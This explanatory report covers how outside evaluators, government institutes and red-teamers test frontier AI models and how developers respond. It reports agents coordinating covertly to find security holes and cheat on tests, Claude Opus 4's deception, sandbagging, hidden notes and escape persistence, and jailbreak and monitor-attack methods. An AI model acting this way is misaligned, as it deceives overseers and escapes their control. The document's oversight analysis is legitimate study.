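Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, made the same argument on X. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

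This is a reasonable safety argument, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. A company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would also make this argument. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report by December 4. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne offered to let the company explain each redaction instead.

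On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide the full report or the omitted information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called METR's findings serious, broadly agreed with them and thought it right for the committee to examine the subject, but said the withheld material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, describing this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White gave the same explanation for all the redactions rather than addressing each one.

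Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

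Giving the committee a confidential copy would meet White's objection if the committee could keep it secret. Anthropic has some reason to doubt that it could, because a committee of politicians isn't set up to guard information that rival developers want, and the company couldn't undo a leak. As a compromise, AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read the full report and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. The committee would still be relying on someone else's judgement, but AISI neither wrote nor redacted the report.

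Writing before Byrne's request, Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. Mowshowitz also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would set a better precedent than relying on goodwill, because a company with worse results than Anthropic's would have more reason to refuse a voluntary request.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

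Outside testers depend on a company's staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. Korbak wrote on X that the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak objected that talking to METR was his job and said that OpenAI gave him no further details.

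Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denies this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. Its position is understandable, because staff at a frontier developer handle information that thieves and hostile governments want, and the company could not keep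 that information safe if each employee decided what to share with outsiders. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish the details of an investigation, including fairness to the people it investigated.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that a policy prohibited. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to decide. OpenAI has not been more specific in public, so the case doesn't establish whether the company punishes people for helping evaluators.

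The dismissals may make evaluators' work harder in either case. Other employees know that a colleague whose job included talking to METR was dismissed, and that he attributes this to how he handled those conversations. A cautious engineer may answer an evaluator's next question narrowly or consult a lawyer first. The evaluator may then never learn about more revealing logs that the engineer would otherwise have mentioned, and there will be no redaction to show that anything was left out.

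OpenAI could limit this damage by publishing a list of what its staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission. Under its later agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI approves the employees Apollo can talk to. This is restrictive, but those employees at least know they are allowed to talk.

Adverse findings about OpenAI have continued to appear. On October 22, two weeks after the dispute became public, METR announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If OpenAI wanted to silence METR, it did not succeed, although the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals.

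### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

Developers can also limit what the public learns by choosing which evidence investigators get. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, METR outlined the questions outsiders should answer after such incidents, the access they might need and how they should share the results. METR and Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI for what METR called a "brief independent investigation", and METR published its findings on August 26.

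The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. In a September 9 letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal cited METR's report and other disclosures (Blumenthal, 2026). They described agents that had set up their own message board to coordinate while looking for security holes and ways to cheat on tests, and that had planned to "sacrifice" some of their number as decoys.

Blumenthal was concerned about what the investigators had missed. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry and provided data on only one week of the operation. Other researchers then discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks on an abandoned German website, in nearly 20,000 posts. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June, before the inquiry began.

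Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had provided data from only a limited period, whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether it had given them data about the German site. The senator also asked when the company had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. Answers were due by September 24.

These are questions, not findings, and OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for the limit. The investigators already had more material than they could read in six days, so several more weeks of logs might not have helped much without more time. But if the operation lasted weeks, an accurate report on one week would understate it even with nothing redacted. An evaluator can tell readers about redactions and refused requests, but not about evidence it never knew existed.

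### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra's objection to judgements based on private evidence predates the Anthropic report. She wants evaluators to publish enough for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions. Those scientists would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects AI companies to be among the main beneficiaries. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to swap detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications. These currently rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works. Scientists outside the industry would also benefit. They stand to be harmed if humanity loses control of AI but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, so they would probably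 favour stricter standards.

Publishing an evaluator's data and methods would also let other scientists judge whether its work was competent, so a company would gain less by choosing a lenient evaluator. The company would find it harder to dismiss a recommendation to delay release as one group's opinion if other experts had examined the evidence behind it.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. METR's Hugging Face report included an appendix on its methodology but not the prompts or code behind the analysis. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. METR more or less concedes that the report on Anthropic doesn't meet this standard.

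Cotra's first argument and Anthropic's reason for its redactions concern different information. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's methods for aligning and monitoring models, whereas Anthropic wants to stop them from learning how it makes research faster. A developer that reads how OpenAI's agents avoided detection can improve its own monitoring, but one that reads Anthropic's training metrics might learn how to speed up its research. Cotra's argument is therefore very strong for incidents and for safeguards that the company has since repaired. It is weaker for research acceleration, because evidence that the risk is real may also help others increase it.

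### Having someone compare the two versions

When evidence has to stay secret, the best substitute for publication is review by a second reader who is independent of both the company and the evaluator. METR showed that this can work when it compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports. It found harmless redactions in one report and an understated doubt in another. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for METR's own report on Anthropic.

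A government institute or a national academy could appoint such a reader. Over two years, say, the reader would get the full text of every outside assessment of the leading developers, along with the published version if there was one. For each removed passage, the reader would apply METR's four criteria and record whether the passage made the company look worse or the model look more dangerous. If companies remove only secrets and hazards, unfavourable passages shouldn't be much more common in the removed text than in the published text. The comparison would have to allow for passages such as a working method of attack, which is unfavourable but also hazardous, so the company should remove it.

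An experiment could measure how much the redactions matter. One group of security-cleared experts would read the full report, and a comparable group would read the published version. Both would then say how serious they think the risk is and whether they would delay the model. For the report on Anthropic, if the first group's estimates of the speed-up clustered around two and the second group's ranged from one to three, the redactions would have made the public's estimates less precise without misleading people. But if the first group's estimates were much higher than the second's, or many more of its members wanted a delay, confidentiality would have hidden an adverse finding even though METR published its conclusion.

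The reader would also need a list of what the evaluator requested and did not get, along with the drafts and correspondence, because a criticism can be dropped in a private exchange before anyone redacts it. For an inquiry like the one into Hugging Face, the reader would have to ask the company what other relevant records it held.

Companies could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a fixed delay of perhaps eighteen months, leaving out anything still dangerous. The field moves so quickly that most of the commercial secrets would be out of date by then. Publication would come far too late to help anyone who wanted to stop the original release, but a company that knew its redactions would become public would have a good reason to remove only what it could later justify.

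## Have outside testers' objections changed a release?

Outside testers have often got developers to fix problems before a launch. Published cases of a tester advising against the launch itself are much rarer. The clearest case involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception, partly to catch what its own assessment might miss. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic's system card prints at length, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes maintained the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future instances of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. It could also deliberately do badly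 on a test after learning that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

The snapshot schemed so often that Apollo objected to its release, writing, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. The snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems, and its attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

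Anthropic accepted most of the findings, which largely matched what its own staff had seen. It blamed them mainly on the snapshot being too willing to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), which Anthropic had not yet fixed in the version Apollo tested. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the sort of prompt an ordinary assistant would get. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as toy company names, made the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

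Anthropic then released a later version, so the public never got the snapshot Apollo had objected to. It is unclear how much Apollo's advice contributed. Anthropic already knew about the defect and would probably have worked on it anyway. The advice may have made the work more urgent, but Anthropic's reply gives no date for it and mentions no change to the launch schedule.

Apollo did not get to check the final model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from these tests for that version. Anthropic inferred from its own automated audit, among other evidence, that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. One critic, in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, found it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive this advice and not bring Apollo back for the final version. The critic thought it far worse that other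 companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

The criticism is fair, since Apollo already had its scenarios and could have rerun them. A related problem was still largely present at launch. If Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on. Anthropic trained against this behaviour only very late, and relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

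Apollo had also advised against internal deployment, but Anthropic's reply deals only with the model it released.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

Any useful objection to gpt-oss had to come before OpenAI released it in August 2025 for anyone to download. After that, OpenAI could not patch or withdraw the model, whereas a company can do both with a model like Claude Opus 4. OpenAI warned in the model card that a determined attacker could retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

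OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse to see whether an attacker could push it past the company's "High" threshold for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. It asked outside reviewers the narrower question of whether it had run this test well. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, explains that a recommendation counted as in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the experiments and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the model.

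METR submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the expert baseline, so a wrong score on it could have affected whether OpenAI put a model in its High category. METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also made the training data more like the test by adding biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

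OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, and it gave METR reasons for declining the others. METR counts eight, perhaps because it considered one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them.

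This is the best published example of a developer answering outsiders point by point, but OpenAI's answers improved the measurement without giving the reviewers any say over the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, concludes that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier, and says these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. METR's work therefore strengthened the evidence for a launch that METR had not assessed. The process gave reviewers no way to object that a model this capable should not be downloadable at all. Without the High criteria, a reviewer who believed this also could not show that the model had crossed OpenAI's own threshold.

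OpenAI required one material edit before METR could publish its account. METR had to remove a comparison of the final paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed evidence of how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation about the criteria.

### Flaws that government institutes reported

Government institutes have a longer record of getting safeguards changed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that Britain's AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. This was about two months before the company launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and three months before it launched GPT-5. AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded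 by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. One set of flaws had let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation.

AISI thought the moderation system as a whole had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked universally took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. OpenAI does not say which fixes came before which launch, and it describes the work as continuous rather than tied to a particular release.

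The same OpenAI announcement describes fixes prompted by the American institute, CAISI, but these came after launch. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the design, and then found two new security flaws in the released product. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, CAISI could take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but users had been exposed until then.

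A tester's objection to a product's basic design is harder to fix in a day. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI was more worried that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, because that monitoring could be a single point of failure. VentureBeat says red-teamers' results led to large changes in the product's architecture, but it doesn't say that they resolved FAR.AI's concern.

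In 2026, AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours but could not verify OpenAI's repair. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that a configuration issue prevented verification, so more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to supply a correctly configured system.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI developed some of these jailbreaks within hours and that they supported long tasks such as writing software exploits. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

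A tester could reasonably have seen that pattern as a reason to delay the release. If every round produces a new universal attack, blocking the latest one is little evidence that the next will fail. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders while they still had an advantage. Counting jailbreaks can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on who would use the model and how quickly defenders would act.

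A flaw alone can't be a reason to stop a launch, or no model would ever come out. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. An objection based on how much effort an attack takes would be more useful than one based on whether an attack exists, provided the developer and tester had agreed beforehand how much effort an attack should require.

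### Washington's power in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that requires several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public launch. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so Apollo's findings about deception would not obviously count. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

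The order gave officials time to examine a model but no power to block its release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found that it could use export controls to do so.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the flaw during a call with White House officials on June 11. Fortune's sources say the call was about something else and had already been scheduled, but Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, quote a source who said Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback.

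According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent the early part of June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The controls barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut everyone out because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

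The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It considers this routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards block only as a margin of safety. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted reluctantly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who also blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns.

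Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

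An outsider's finding therefore prompted the government to take a model off the market. But Amazon's researchers apparently used the released model, so they were not objecting as pre-release testers. Their chief executive could also speak to the White House. A freelance biologist with the same evidence but without that access would have needed a law to rely on, a lawyer and an official willing to read the report.

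OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. That week, Sam Altman told staff that it would start as a limited preview instead, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. OpenAI says it narrowed the launch at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 report that the administration had approved a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began.

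The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* attributes the request to cybersecurity concerns like those about Fable. AISI had been finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 all along, but no public account says that its results reached the American officials or influenced them. METR's evaluation came out on the day of the preview, and nobody has linked it to the decision either. The Center for American Progress traces the executive order to Anthropic's own announcement in April of what Mythos could do, not to an outside tester.

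Export controls are a poor way for outside testers to object to a release, even for someone who thinks Fable should have waited. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and after the fact. The Center for American Progress cites the administration's feud with Anthropic over military contracts as a reason for distrust, although Sacks denied any connection. If Anthropic is right about the flaw, a day's work by CAISI beforehand might have avoided the shutdown. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a good deal to AISI, which relies on developers' consent.

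### The cases by result

| Result | Case | When the developer heard | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards changed | AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | From about two months before the first launch | OpenAI's technical teams | Fixes to the product, enforcement and classifiers |
| Safeguards changed, fix unconfirmed | AISI on GPT-5.5 | Not published | OpenAI | Several updates that AISI could not verify |
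| Safeguards changed, more attacks expected | AISI on GPT-5.6 | In every round before launch | OpenAI | Blocks on the reported attacks |
| Model changed, tester's influence unclear | Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4 | Not published | Anthropic | Release of a later version without a retest by Apollo |
| Release unchanged, evidence improved | METR on gpt-oss | Apparently some weeks before launch | OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group | Eight or nine of 17 recommendations adopted |
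| Release narrowed, tester's influence unknown | US government on GPT-5.6 | Shortly before launch | OpenAI | Limited preview from June 26, approval for a broad launch by July 8 |
| Model withdrawn after launch | Amazon on Fable 5 | Within days of launch | Anthropic, then the White House | 19 days without access, then a new classifier |

None of these cases shows a developer postponing a launch because an outside tester asked it to. Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 did not postpone that model's launch, and it is unknown whether the red-teamer Nathan Labenz had any effect on GPT-4 by contacting OpenAI's board.

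### Why the public cases may mislead

An objection can change a release without outsiders knowing. Suppose a tester tells a company in March that a model planned for April is unsafe, and the company agrees and delays the launch until June. If the company never announced the April date, outsiders see an ordinary launch. The company has little reason to mention the delay, and the tester may need the company's permission to disclose it. Developers could therefore be responding to objections more often than the table shows.

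Companies could also be less responsive than the published cases suggest, because a company that overrules a tester can leave the disagreement out of its system card. Anthropic deserves credit for printing Apollo's advice in full, but it isn't publicly known how many similar recommendations have stayed private. The two kinds of missing case would bias an estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

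The success stories also come mainly from the companies. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it directs readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Those posts are probably accurate, but a company announcing a partnership chooses its best examples, and an institute that needs continued access may be happy to let it.

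Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether an outside tester's objection changed a release when the company's own staff had found the same problem, as in Anthropic's response to Apollo. The tester's report might still help worried employees win an argument with colleagues who want to launch on time, but a system card wouldn't show that.

### A published log of objections

A company could answer most of this by publishing a log with each system card. For every outside tester, the log would list the checkpoint tested, the date of any recommendation, the person or committee who received it, and the launch date planned at the time. The tester would choose one of five options: no objection, release after a named change, delay, do not release, or unable to judge. The company would add its reply and reasons, what it changed, and whether the tester had checked the final version.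 It could leave out working attacks and trade secrets and still publish the recommendation.

OpenAI has already done something close to this for gpt-oss, and it publishes addenda on its *Deployment safety* page even for small updates, so this would add little paperwork. The log should also include testers who found no reason to object, because otherwise readers couldn't tell what share of tests led to objections. For example, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its list of its work. A log would show whether METR took any position on the launch.

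The planned launch date is the most important entry on the form and the easiest to misreport. Companies could file it with AISI or CAISI when testing begins and publish it later. Testers should also submit their own entries, because a developer that controlled the form might persuade them to describe an objection as a suggestion.

Suppose that after two years the log covered 30 launches, and testers had advised delay in six of them. If five of those six slipped by more than a week, compared with four of the other 24, the objections would look influential. Researchers would then have to check whether the company's staff had already recorded the same flaw and asked for more time. If launches slipped just as often when only the testers had objected, the testers could claim to have influenced the releases. If launches slipped only when staff had objected too, the testers would mainly be confirming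 the staff's concerns. Either finding would be tentative with so few cases, so it would help if all the leading developers used the same form.

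## What can individual red-teamers and contract workers do?

All the testers in those cases had an institution behind them. When Apollo Research refused to assess Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the refusal. If one of thirty individually recruited experts refuses to give an opinion, the company still has the other twenty-nine and can leave the refusal out of its system card. Apollo, METR and Transluce have negotiated rights such as explaining redactions or writing to a board committee, but those rights belong to the organisations. An expert who tests alone usually has to sign whatever agreement the company sends. A vendor's contract worker may have no agreement with the developer, and the vendor wants to keep the developer as a customer.

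### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI gave some customers an early look at the model that became GPT-4. Nathan Labenz worked at one of them, Waymark, which makes video adverts with AI. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff underestimated the model. He asked to join a safety review, and they added him to the red team. He told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

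Labenz says the red team had about 30 members, only half of whom took much part. OpenAI gave them little guidance and no launch date. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay.

The first version would help with anything. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered when Labenz began its reply for it with "happy to help". OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce the problem, so he sent them screenshots. That detail comes from a longer spoken account, which the nonprofit 80,000 Hours included in its podcast.

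Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 because he thought the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. But he was worried about the next model, since OpenAI's models seemed to be gaining power much faster than the company was learning to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4, and what it would do if it could not control a stronger model. The staff were friendly but wouldn't say. He warned them that he would feel obliged to tell someone more senior, and they neither encouraged nor forbade it.

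Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board before anyone else. They put him in touch with a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but never used it. Labenz urged the board member to try the model and to find out whether the company's controls were keeping up. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called Labenz to a video meeting and ended his access. Another red-teamer, apparently afraid that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more, had told them that Labenz was talking to people outside OpenAI. The board member then wrote to say that Labenz was guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would stay inside the company from then on.

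OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so we know its reasons only from Labenz. They are easy to defend but incomplete. GPT-4 was secret, and Labenz had described its abilities to people outside the company, but he went to them because OpenAI's staff would not tell him whether it had set conditions for a release or how it planned to control stronger models. If the company had given its red-teamers the name of one board member, he would have had much less reason to ask his friends. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about five months later, so it still had time to act on his warning.

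It is hard to tell whether the warning achieved anything. Labenz never learned what the board member found. He thinks the episode may at most have contributed to the board's later distrust of Altman, though Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone involved denied that Altman was dismissed over a specific safety dispute. Labenz became more confident in OpenAI a few weeks after his own removal, when it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had tested. He later advised the company to tell red-teamers more about its plans, because some might otherwise become radicalised. Staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

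OpenAI was slower to act on one of the flaws Labenz had reported. He had submitted a prompt that openly told the model to play a criminal and trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name. He tried it again on each new version of GPT-4 and wrote to OpenAI whenever it worked. The company thanked him each time, but no version refused the prompt until November 2023, and a subtler wording still succeeded. He kept quiet about all this for a year, partly because he didn't want to damage his relationship with OpenAI, which was featuring Waymark on its website.

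Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert and another member of the GPT-4 red team, criticised OpenAI publicly after the launch. The Financial Times (2023) reported his fear that newly added plug-ins would lead to a world where humans were "out of the loop". By then the public had the model, and any well-informed outsider could have made the same criticism.

### The Sora protest

Testers who act together are harder to ignore. On November 26, 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, set up a Hugging Face page where anyone could use it to make ten-second videos. They posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" beside it. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) describes the artists as volunteers. *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (Silicon Republic, 2024) reports that more than 600 artists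 signed the letter. Most of them may never have used Sora, since *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* (Data Phoenix) reports only that "at least two" members of the group had early access.

The protesters complained that they were unpaid "R&D" for a company that could easily afford to pay them. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve any video before they circulated it widely, and they felt it wanted them only to say nice things. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* gives these two grievances as the point of the protest, and neither is a claim that Sora was unsafe.

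OpenAI shut down access after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the company apparently blocked all early users, not just the protesters. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers had no duty to use the tool or give feedback. It said they only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details. It added that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards.

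Unlike Labenz, the artists got a public answer within a day. But a tester who thinks a model is dangerous can hardly protest by giving the public access to it, and this protest also caused uninvolved testers to lose their access. The complaint about publicity matters more for safety than the one about pay, because a company that decides which outputs testers may show can hide disturbing videos as well as clumsy ones.

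### Fifty thousand people on Anthropic's platforms

Contract workers greatly outnumber expert red-teamers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors vetted them. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, which let them see far more of a model than people who only score fixed replies.

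Anthropic gave these figures in its August 2026 risk report, where it disclosed a mistake. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not worked on these platforms, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

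Many people could therefore have noticed that a safeguard was missing. The Next Web does not mention whether any of them told Anthropic. Most would have had little reason to, since someone hired by a vendor to write dangerous prompts may well assume that the client switched the filter off on purpose, unless they know it should be on.

Anthropic acted quickly on an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web doesn't identify who sent the tip, so it may or may not have come from another contractor. But the tip was about a security breach with an obvious remedy. A contract worker who says that a model should not launch is asking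 for something much more expensive, which the security team can't resolve quickly.

Both incidents give Anthropic good reasons to restrict contract workers. The company acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Stricter screening would reduce that danger with little burden on honest workers. Showing everyone less of the model would also reduce it, but honest workers would then find fewer problems.

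### Who the companies' policies cover

A person with no negotiated rights may still be able to use a developer's whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records what companies said about theirs in late 2025. Z.ai preferred not to answer. The table combines the other companies' answers with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, 2026.

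| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the policy? | Yes | No | Only the code of conduct | No |
| Who is protected besides employees? | Contractors in 2025; anyone providing services to OpenAI from 2026 | Contractors, research collaborators, and vendors with system access | Contractors, research collaborators, and vendors with system access | No answer given |
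| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no specified protection |
| Can a report reach the board? | Yes, if Compliance escalates it | No answer given | Yes | Board not listed as a recipient |
| Promised timetable | None for safety concerns | No answer given | Apparently 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update and 90 to finish | None |

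The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' whistleblowing policies on several points. For the range of people protected, Anthropic got 10 and OpenAI got 3. For letting those people read the policy, Anthropic got 0 and OpenAI got 10. On these scores, a vendor's worker was better protected at Anthropic but could not read the policy.

xAI's policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. A tester who thought a lawful launch was reckless would have had nothing to report under it.

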